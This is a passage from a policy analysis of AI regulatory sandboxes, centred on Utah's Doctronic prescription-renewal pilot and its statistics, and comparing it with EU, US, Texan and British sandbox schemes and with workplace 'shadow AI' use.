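2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed.
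3. The AI asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict, or suggest a complication, it escalates the case, meaning that it passes it to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

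The original list had 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It left out injected drugs and controlled substances, which people may misuse. The AI cannot start a patient on a new drug or change a dose, and patients can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician.

### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
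|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case until another 1,000 patients have used the service.

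The office has since changed the requirements for leaving phase one. Doctronic must now fill 250 prescriptions within a group of drugs and get the office's approval before that group can move to phase two. The change makes sense because safely renewing allergy tablets is little evidence that Doctronic can safely renew blood thinners.

Doctronic's agreement lists the measures for judging its AI, including how often doctors agree with it, but sets no passing scores. The office therefore has to decide whether the results are good enough after seeing them, when it has already announced the pilot and may want it to succeed. The state corrected this in its later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99%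 of the next 1,000.

### The first five months

Doctronic published results from the first five months of phase one in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What the AI did | What the doctors decided | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, but a second agreed with the AI | 43 |
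| | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Escalated to a doctor (28%) | Doctor agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| | Doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and at least one of the two reviewers agreed with 97%. Doctors judged 69% of its escalations correct. The AI erred mostly on the side of caution, which is the better way to err for a system that renews prescriptions.

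However, the company's own doctors reviewed the cases, and the 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. A second doctor looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could only raise the score. A second check on a sample of the approved cases might have found some that the first doctor should have questioned. The 91% figure is the better guide, and it would fall below Legion's pass mark.

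The 91% figure can reasonably be defended, because doctors often disagree with one another. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Many disagreements were about missing information rather than a bad decision. According to TechTarget, in the 9% of cases where the first doctor hesitated, the doctor wanted something more, such as laboratory results. But reviewers worked from what the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that the AI had never asked about.

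Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors had found many escalations unnecessary. That would make the service more useful, but the published figures would then apply to an older version. The office would need new figures to tell whether the change had also let through requests that should have gone to a doctor.

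The pilot was small. From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests and its AI completed fewer than 600, according to company data that the public radio station KUER published in October and Nonalgorithmic summarises. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The two percentages probably measure different things, since a request can fail before the AI makes a recommendation, for example if the drug is not on the list.

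Evidence of benefit is even more limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported only anecdotes, such as patients valuing a service available at night or in their own language. The office had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. It had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as posing a "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. An outside security test found weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately manipulating the system, but the office judged that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

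### What 250 cases can rule out

Seeing no serious harm in 250 renewals rules out only serious-harm rates above about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. This assumes that every renewal has the same chance of causing serious harm and that one patient's outcome does not affect another's. Under those assumptions, a service that caused serious harm in 12 of every 1,000 renewals would still have about a 5% chance, (1 − 0.012)^250, of causing none in 250.

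A quick way to get the same result is to divide three by the number of cases:

| Renewals with no serious harm | Highest harm rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Serious harm from a routine renewal should be rare, so even a rate of 1% would be alarming. A service with that rate would still have about an 8% chance of causing no serious harm in 250 cases.

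The calculation also rests on assumptions that favor the AI. In phase one a doctor approves each renewal before the patient gets the drug, so a clean record shows that the AI and the doctor are safe together but gives little evidence of what would happen without the doctor. The most useful evidence from phase one is how often a doctor stopped a renewal that would have hurt someone, and the agreement rates do not separate those cases from minor differences of opinion. Doctronic can also report only the harm it learns about. A patient whose kidneys slowly deteriorate on the wrong dose may never connect the problem with a $4 renewal.

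Pass marks based on agreement have a similar weakness. Legion can pass phase one with up to four disagreements in 250 cases. An AI that doctors disagreed with 3% of the time in the long run would still have about a one-in-eight chance of passing. The second test, over 1,000 cases, is much harder to pass by luck, but by then patients are getting their drugs before a doctor reviews the renewal.

Doctronic would need a long time to collect larger samples. If the state groups drugs by the nine classes on Doctronic's list, the company must fill 2,250 prescriptions to get all of them out of phase one. At fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, that would take almost three years, about as long as an agreement can last with both extensions. Either the service will have to grow substantially, or the state will have to let the common drugs advance while doctors keep checking the rest. The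 second option seems sensible because different classes, such as blood thinners and vitamins, don't have to reach phase three together.

### The medical board's objection

The state signed the agreement in October 2025 but did not announce it until 6 January 2026 (Deseret News, 2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of it only after the launch. On 20 April it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued in its letter that a doctor renewing a prescription has to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

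The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the office could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals. It also said the board should have agreed in a public meeting on its letter, which 11 of its 14 members had signed.

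The state's reply answers the demand for suspension, because phase one is much like a telehealth service in which a doctor approves a request after reading a questionnaire. It is a weaker answer to the board's main worry about what happens when the doctors step back. The state also had no good reason to leave the board out, since Doctronic's proposal promised to share its results with the board and more than two months passed between the signing and the announcement. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the pilot's five-member oversight panel was made up of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

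Other critics focused on the move to phases two and three. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe and effective. A March article in JAMA Health Forum, summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), noted that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. It also warned that AI renewals could remove a reason for visits, since doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and may then find an unrelated problem. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that renewing a prescription often requires individual judgement and is not a low-risk administrative task.

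Both sides are partly right. A careful doctor reassesses the patient, but many renewals go into a queue where a covering clinician approves them with little individual review, as the state's policy office argued in May. The AI should be compared with renewals as doctors actually handle them, but nobody in the dispute produced figures on how often an ordinary renewal catches a problem. Without that baseline, even a very high agreement rate cannot show whether patients are better or worse off.

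### The May memorandum

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, dealt with the information that the AI lacks. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full medical record may also contain blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay. The memorandum considered three options:

- **Option A: require the records.** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it had retrieved the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment.
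- **Option B: encourage access.** Doctronic would have to recommend one of those two steps on the patient's first or second visit. If the patient declined, it would record why and could still renew the prescription.
- **Option C: change nothing.**

The office recommended option B. It noted that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days without a doctor's approval, and that many telehealth doctors work without a patient's earlier records. It also feared that option A would shut out people who need the service most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

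That last concern seems overstated, because option A would have excluded only people who had no record and were unwilling to take a free appointment. The office acknowledged that emergency refills are not a full defence of the pilot, because missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's drugs treat. Option B does show why patients refuse, which the state would not otherwise learn.

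The office also argued that the list already left out the drugs for which a full record matters most. Yet the same memorandum wanted recent blood test results on file for several drugs that were still on it. It proposed these changes:

- Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and other drugs of that type.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, planned surgery and other risks, and escalate the case if the patient reports any. Patients should get 30 days' supply at first and see a doctor at about 90 days.
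- The AI should not renew short courses of steroids on its own, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a doctor after 60 days.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, should have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days.

These proposals suggest that the board's concerns had merit. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about several of these drugs, and the office adopted much of what they wanted after consulting clinical experts. If the state had consulted the board before launch, patients might have had the safeguards from the start. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, from the list.

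The memorandum also covered liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of the customer's fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed to strike the malpractice disclaimer and to stop Doctronic from applying the other two terms to AI renewals. The agreement had preserved patients' right to sue from the start, but a company could have used its terms of service to weaken that right. The office now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

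### The October pilots

In October 2026 Utah announced new pilots covering prescription renewals, acne and postpartum physical therapy, along with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI joined Doctronic and Legion in renewing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness can assess patients and prescribe physical therapy exercises. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

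Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest, because its AI can diagnose acne and write a first prescription. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Nolla's patients lack a safeguard that renewals have, which is a doctor's earlier judgement that the patient needs the drug. The state has limited the possible harm in other ways, by allowing Nolla to treat only adults with mild or moderate acne, and only with topical treatments such as creams. Its system must also turn away or escalate patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

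Nolla's rules also improve on Doctronic's:

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the first prescriptions | One doctor, with a second if the first has doubts | Two independent doctors |
| Pass mark for leaving the first phase | None in the agreement | At least 95% agreement, and no patient whom the system should have turned away |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

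If a serious injury or major system failure occurs in one of these diagnosis and treatment pilots, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. The state does not have to show first that the product is unsafe. California's rules gave the DMV a similar advantage over Cruise, whereas the FDA had to prove its case against Makena while the drug stayed on sale.

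Outside evaluators address one of the main criticisms of Doctronic's pilot. Audit firms and academic health organisations are to examine decision logs with patients' names removed and test whether the safeguards work. They will also vet new proposals before approval. The state will need the help, since it had about 40 more proposals waiting when it briefed the medical board. A joint working group with the board now also reviews clinical proposals.

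### The draft law

On 24 November the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published a draft law for the legislature's 2027 session, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. It divides clinical AI into three classes:

- An **assistive** system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but a licensed provider makes each decision.
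- A **directive** system follows an approved protocol and acts before any provider has looked at the case.
- An **integrated autonomous** system can make a diagnosis, choose a treatment or write a prescription with no meaningful review.

A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider judges the particular output for the particular patient before it takes effect and can change or reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards does not count, nor does review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

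Under this definition, Doctronic's doctors provide meaningful review only in phase one, and perhaps not always then, given how often they wanted more information. Phases two and three rely on later checks and samples, which do not qualify under the draft. Doctronic could still operate in those phases under an agreement with the state, which the draft requires for directive and autonomous systems.

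The draft would also forbid agreements to waive malpractice liability. When a system acts before a clinician reviews the case, patients could sue anyone who controls it as they would a health care provider, and could recover the full amount from any one of those parties. A hospital that sets up such a system might therefore be liable along with the developer. That would give both a reason to keep testing after the state's formal checks become lighter.

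If lawmakers pass it, the draft would turn a programme for occasional exceptions into the only legal way to run autonomous clinical AI in Utah. That would give companies a strong reason to accept supervision, as the threat of securities law did for Canada's cryptocurrency platforms. It could also lead to the same difficulty when the agreements end, because they can last three years at most and the state has not settled what should follow. Its slides for the medical board list several possibilities, including permanent supervision by doctors and a licence for the AI itself after a monitored "digital residency". If the state has not chosen by the time the first agreements expire, it will have to close services that patients use or find a way to keep extending temporary terms.

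### Whether the pilots reduced unsanctioned use

Before its agreement with Utah, Doctronic sold AI chat and visits with licensed doctors but had no AI renewal service for the state to supervise. It took the idea to Utah because the law blocked it. Under the break-even test, its renewal service is therefore an added deployment. Utah likewise justifies Legion's pilot by a shortage of mental health care rather than a need to control companies that were already prescribing without permission.

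The individual renewals are harder to classify, because patients would have done different things without the service. Some would have called their doctor's office, so for them the pilot replaces an ordinary renewal. Others would have run out of medicine. Doctors link poor adherence to medication with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and both Doctronic and the state cite that figure. But an expired prescription is only one reason people stop taking their drugs, and a $4 renewal does not help someone who cannot afford the medicine or dislikes its side effects. A few patients might have borrowed pills or ordered them from an unlicensed website, and only they would count as people the pilot drew away from unsanctioned use.

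The state could learn much about the pilot's benefit at little cost. Doctronic could ask each patient how they would otherwise have renewed the prescription. The Surescripts records it already checks could also show whether a patient's supply had run out before the request, and whether patients who used the AI had fewer gaps in their medication afterwards. Comparing them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way would give the office a first estimate of the benefit to weigh against the risk.

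For now, the effect on safety is probably small, whether good or bad, because there are few renewals and a doctor approves each of them in phase one. The agreement doesn't cover Doctronic's more widely used service, a free chat that tells people about their symptoms and health conditions. That chat had handled more than 14 million conversations by the time the company applied to Utah.

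## AI sandboxes in European, American and British law

Utah negotiates with one company at a time, but governments elsewhere are writing AI sandboxes into general law, with the same terms for everyone who qualifies. The European Union's scheme is in force, two US federal bills have stalled, and Britain runs a small sandbox for medical AI and has proposed a broader one.

These schemes offer companies very different terms. Some involve an official in a test and leave the ordinary rules in place, which can raise scrutiny even for deployments diverted from the ordinary approval route. Others stop enforcing a rule in exchange for reports, which lowers scrutiny unless the conditions make up for the lost protection.

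### The European Union's supervised tests

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or performs a safety function in a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must show that it meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Article 57 requires member states to set up sandboxes where companies can develop and test AI before selling it.

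The current text, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* (ai-act-law.eu), describes a supervised test. The company and the national authority agree on a time-limited plan that sets safeguards and may include testing in real-world conditions. The authority then advises the company on how to meet the law and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the company cannot reduce a significant risk, the authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently.

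The legal relief is narrow. Authorities cannot fine a company under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The same protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the test and gave guidance. The company remains liable for any damage its experiment causes to other people.

The faster route comes at the end of the test, when the authority writes an exit report on the test and its results. The bodies that later assess the product must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent. In principle this route involves extra effort by officials, who examine the system early so that their colleagues can reuse the work. But an assessor might rely too heavily on a favourable report from an authority that has spent months helping the company, which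 is the kind of capture Hilary Allen fears in financial sandboxes.

Outsiders would find it hard to check, because the exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. Even the European Commission needs the company's consent to read it. A company whose test went badly has little reason to agree, so others may never learn from the failure. However, the authorities must publish annual reports, or extracts from them, covering incidents and lessons learned.

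The Article 57 sandbox is poorly suited to bringing in unsanctioned products because it is for systems that are not yet on the market. A company already selling a high-risk system illegally could enter a new one but would get no cover for the old one. The sandbox may still help developers who would otherwise have launched without realizing that the law applied. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that calling a product a "beta" does not exempt it and that giving it away can still count as putting it on the market. This clear legal duty gives developers a reason to seek advice, as securities law did for Canada's cryptocurrency platforms.

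### Europe's later deadlines

Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to provide a sandbox, a year longer than the original law allowed. They can share one or join an existing scheme. The Commission's AI Office may also open one at EU level for certain systems built on general-purpose models, with priority for smaller companies.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made these changes, also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay include late technical standards and the slow creation of the national authorities that are also supposed to run the sandboxes.

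The postponement makes the sandbox less attractive for now, because protection from fines is worth little to a company until the requirements apply. Guidance is still useful, especially to a small company preparing for 2027, but a company that only wants to avoid penalties can wait.

Spain started its sandbox early, under a 2023 decree, and in 2025 chose 12 high-risk systems for the first round. The AI Office must keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, but a list does not show how many companies have finished a test or what happened to the people involved. Annual reports begin one year after a sandbox opens, so a country that opens one on the last permitted day will not have to report on it until August 2028.

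Companies can also test high-risk AI on real people outside a sandbox. Under Article 60 of the original 2024 act, the provider submits a plan to the national authority, and the plan is approved automatically if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law rules that out. Tests can last up to six months and be extended once by the same length. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. These conditions make automatic approval less risky because mistaken predictions can be overridden.

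The 2026 amendments widened real-world testing through provisions that have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. One provision, Article 60a, covers products such as machinery that mostly follow their own safety laws. A member state may allow tests of high-risk AI in these products after it writes a detailed framework and notifies the Commission. Europe has therefore opened more ways to test AI on the public before most of the rules for high-risk systems take effect. *Testbed Europe* argues that the whole act works as a system for organising experiments and settles, among other things, "who bears technological uncertainty". It also acknowledges that nobody can measure the system's effects yet because much of it is not operating.

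### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* in September 2025. The bill would let companies request waivers of federal rules that hinder an AI product. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, would run the programme.

Almost any company that uses AI could apply. A product or a business method qualifies if it uses AI even in part, and the applicant needs only a US business or a plan to set one up. OSTP could waive regulations, guidance and even published answers to frequently asked questions, though not the statutes behind them. An application would go through these steps:

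1. The company lists each rule it wants waived, the expected benefits, the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them.
2. OSTP has 14 days to send the application to the agencies responsible for those rules.
3. Each agency has 90 days to approve or deny its part, and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it does not object and may proceed.
4. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP's director, who has 60 days to decide whether the company has answered the agency's concerns.
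5. Before the waiver takes effect, the company signs an agreement with OSTP and the agency that sets out the safeguards.

The appeal gives OSTP more power than the presumption does. An agency that misses its deadline would still be a party to the written agreement, but the White House could overrule an agency that refuses. OSTP, a policy office, could then make the final decision on a medical product instead of the FDA. The bill lists the programme's purposes as encouraging AI products, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, and does not include safety.

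A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for up to ten years in total. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach. New evidence of harm might count as a material change, but the company would not have to show that the product had worked. In Germany, by contrast, a health app's provisional listing ends unless its maker shows that the app works.

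The bill does require some evidence after deployment. A company must report within 72 hours any incident that harms a consumer's health, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice. It must also file general reports 40 days after the waiver starts, a month after its halfway point and a month before it ends. Under a two-year waiver, almost a year would pass between the first report and the second. Doctronic reports to Utah every month, and Zoox reported monthly to NHTSA under its first exemption.

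The definition of economic damage is also narrow, covering only "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. An AI system's wrongful denial of a loan would probably not qualify, although some such cases might count as unfair practices. The agencies weigh the same short list of risks when they decide whether to grant a waiver, and discrimination is not on it.

Stopping a dangerous product could take too long. If a company breaks its agreement, OSTP must give it 30 days to correct the problem before revoking the waiver, and the programme has no emergency suspension like the one that let California take Cruise's driverless cars off the road. While the company complies, agencies cannot fine it or suspend its licence for breaking a waived rule. Consumers keep their existing right to sue for actual damages, which would give companies a reason to be careful even when agencies cannot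 act.

### Whether the bill adds oversight or removes it

Cruz told a committee hearing that a sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, to build, to compete", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee says in *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* that the SANDBOX Act targets outdated or inflexible rules and includes safeguards against fraud and risks to health and public safety. Some rules fit that description, such as the requirement for brake pedals in driverless cars.

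Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* emphasises that companies would accept extra oversight and reporting in return for a temporary waiver. This is a fair point, because companies don't have to report incidents involving most AI products to a US federal agency, so a company with a waiver would have to tell the government more than many of its competitors do.

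The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, takes the opposite view. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which it published in September 2026, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Two features of the text support that description. OSTP's director could propose waiving any federal rule if the director thought that would advance AI, and could overrule the responsible agency if it refused. Once such a waiver was in place, any company could apply to use it, so it could exempt a whole industry without the agency rewriting its rule.

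The bill would also create a fast track for repealing rules. Each year OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. OSTP could add others "for any reason". A House committee would then have ten legislative days to act before losing control of the proposal, and the House would debate it for two hours.

One good reason to grant waivers is to learn which rules are useless and should be repealed, but the evidence could easily mislead Congress. The companies that apply may be more careful than average, and they operate under agreed safeguards that would disappear if Congress repealed the rule for everyone. They also write the reports. Like Doctronic's first 250 renewals, a few years without incidents at small scale would reveal little about rare but serious harm.

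The bill went to Cruz's committee the day he introduced it, and LegisLetter's *SANDBOX Act* lists that referral as its latest action. It is not law, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The AI labs in the CLARITY Act

Another proposal is in the U.S. Senate's *Clarity Act*, a cryptocurrency bill. Section 10509 of its July 2026 text would require six financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to set up "AI Innovation Labs". The idea came from a bipartisan bill that FedScoop reported on when its sponsors reintroduced it. That version also covered the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment markets, but the July text of Section 10509 does not.

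A bank or lender would apply with an "alternative compliance strategy" in which it names a regulation, asks the agency to waive or modify it, and proposes another way to comply. It would have to explain how it would manage the risks and show that the project would serve consumers or the public, bring a business benefit such as greater efficiency, and pose no threat to the financial system or national security. If the applicant shows that it more likely than not meets these tests, the agency would have to approve the project.

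Replacing a rule with another method is sensible in principle. For example, a lender might offer to test its model's decisions for bias every month instead of following a procedure written for human loan officers. Douglas Sarro recommended much the same approach for financial sandboxes.

The danger is that an application is automatically approved if the agency misses its deadline, even if no one has read it. The agency has 120 days to decide and can take 120 more. It would normally set limits on the project in its approval letter, so an automatically approved project would presumably run under the limits the company proposed. An understaffed agency would therefore lose its say over the applications it didn't have time to examine.

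Once a project begins, the agency can enforce the regulation only in the way the company's strategy sets out. It can still act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe banking practices, and it can ask a court to stop a project that poses an immediate danger to consumers. But the section doesn't require companies to report incidents, and it sets no maximum length for projects. Regulators could make reporting a condition of each approval, but their rules would have to guarantee every project at least a year.

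The same bill contains a stricter sandbox for cryptocurrency firms, run by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It has size limits and a two-year term, which a firm can extend by one year only if it is making real progress towards leaving. Such an exit rule could have helped Canada's regulators with their cryptocurrency platforms. The AI labs have no such rule, although a bank's AI model could affect far more customers than a new crypto firm.

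In Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), 78 civil rights, labour and consumer organisations urge senators to reject the labs. The organisations accept that AI could cut costs, prevent fraud and widen access to credit, but argue that financial companies already use it legally for customer service, lending and trading. This is their best argument, because if lenders can already deploy AI under the ordinary rules, most projects in the labs would have gone ahead without them, and the labs would remove protection without reaching anyone new.

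The letter exaggerates when it describes firms operating "without regulatory supervision, oversight, or enforcement". Agencies would keep some powers, and the labs could waive regulations but not statutes. For instance, federal credit law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why, and a CFPB regulation fills in the details. If that regulation were waived, lenders would still have to give reasons. The letter's warnings about AI trading also fit the July text less well, because the labs don't cover the SEC's rules. Its concern about redress has more substance, since the section, unlike Cruz's bill, has no clause protecting customers' right to sue.

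If an agency rejects an application, it must wait 30 days before taking enforcement action over the project. This could help to draw in companies that are already breaking a rule. A lender with a system of doubtful legality, for example, would have a month to switch it off. After that, the agency would know whom to investigate, so lenders with the most to hide would still have good reason to stay away.

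The Senate voted 49 to 50 on 15 September 2026 against moving the bill forward (EconoTimes, *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms*, 2026). The bill needed 60 votes. A further coalition letter opposing the labs was sent for that vote (Center for Democracy and Technology, *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI*, 2026). But the vote was hardly about the labs, since the bill's main purpose was to set the first federal rules for the crypto industry (Nam, *This bill could reshape crypto in America*, 2026). In mid-November its supporters were still trying to win over Democrats by changing the crypto provisions (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026).

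The European sandbox and the two American proposals differ most on what happens when officials are slow and how long the relief can last:

| | EU sandbox | SANDBOX Act | CLARITY Act's AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company avoids | Fines, if it follows the plan in good faith | Enforcement of the waived rules | Enforcement of the rule, except as its own strategy provides |
| If the agency does not answer | No test without an agreed plan | OSTP presumes no objection after 90 to 120 days | Automatic approval after 240 days |
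| Longest term | Set in the plan | 10 years | No maximum |
| What the public learns | Annual reports; exit reports only if both sides agree | Yearly report to Congress that names participants | Yearly report that cannot name participants |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with national sandboxes due by August 2027 | In committee | Blocked in the Senate |

None of these schemes has produced evidence about harm. Neither American programme exists, and the European one is only starting. The studies of financial sandboxes did not measure harm either.

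### Texas and the limits of state waivers

Texas has gone further than Congress. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets a state department approve tests of AI systems for up to 36 months without the licences that state law would otherwise require. During a test, the attorney general and state agencies cannot punish the company running it for breaking a waived law. They can still enforce the act's own bans, including those on AI designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

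In return, companies report every quarter on how the system performs, how they are reducing its risks and what consumers think of it. Cruz's bill would require less frequent reports. Utah, however, approves trials for 12 months at a time, so its officials must decide sooner whether a trial should continue.

A state can waive only its own laws, so Texas cannot excuse a medical AI company from FDA requirements or a lender from federal credit law. This is a good argument for some kind of federal programme, since national rules govern many of the products that companies most want to test. Cruz's bill would have OSTP accept joint applications for state and federal relief, so a company might not have to negotiate the same trial twice.

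### Britain's Growth Labs and AI Airlock

In October 2025 the British government proposed AI Growth Labs, where companies could test products in areas such as health care and transport while officials temporarily relaxed particular regulations. Companies would need a licence, and breaching its terms could end the test and lead to a fine. The proposal ruled out changes to some rules, including those on consumer protection, safety, workers' rights and intellectual property. If a trial went well, the government could make the relaxed regulations permanent.

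Like the American schemes, the Growth Labs would remove rules, but with a firmer limit on which ones. The effect of that limit would depend largely on how officials interpreted "safety". Many rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement for a professional to check a decision, exist partly for safety, but a company would naturally describe them as paperwork.

The AI Airlock is closer to the EU's model. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, opened it in 2024 for AI products that are hard to assess under existing rules. Companies in the Airlock still need the usual authorisation before they can sell. The pilot began with five products, including software to help with radiology reports. It covered practical problems such as how to detect invented findings in AI-written text, how to explain a prediction to a clinician and how to notice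 when a product's accuracy falls after release. These lessons can improve full review for every later applicant, including companies that never enter the sandbox, but they are not evidence of whether patients did better.

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA extended the programme to mental health, together with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to use. NICE will test new ways of evaluating these products without affecting its live decisions. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing.

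The public has adopted these chatbots faster than the MHRA has regulated them. The MHRA notes that some may have a medical purpose, and so fall under the rules for medical devices, while others may not. A company that describes its chatbot as a general companion may believe it needs no approval, and so has little reason to enter a sandbox. If the MHRA used what it learns to define a medical purpose more clearly, and enforced that definition, companies whose chatbots met it would have a reason to come forward.

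## Unapproved AI at work and faster internal approval

Employees often start using AI before anyone in authority has approved it, as the public did with mental health chatbots. The security industry calls this "shadow AI", and it counts as unsanctioned use when it breaks the employer's policy. Some employers try to reduce it by approving tools faster. In June 2025, officials in England's health service warned doctors not to use AI note-taking tools that fell short of NHS standards. Seven months later, they published a list of suppliers that had declared that they complied.

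### How many people use unapproved AI

The broadest university study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. KPMG, a professional services firm, helped fund it, but University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) states that the university's team did the research independently. The workplace findings come from a smaller group of about 32,000 workers. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work, and that almost half admitted using it inappropriately. Inappropriate use is broader than unapproved use, because employees can also misuse approved tools.

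Verizon, the US telecoms company, publishes a yearly report on data breaches that includes AI use on company devices. In the latest edition, which uses data from 2025, 45% of employees were regular users of AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and 67% of users reached AI services through accounts that did not belong to their employer (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026).

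The 45% covers all employees who regularly use AI, "authorized or not", according to the report's wording as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). Some news outlets, including Verdict, have presented it as the share who use unapproved AI. If the 67% applies to those regular users, about 30% of employees regularly use AI at work through an outside account. That is only a rough guide to unapproved use, because some employers allow personal accounts and monitoring of company devices misses what staff do on their own phones.

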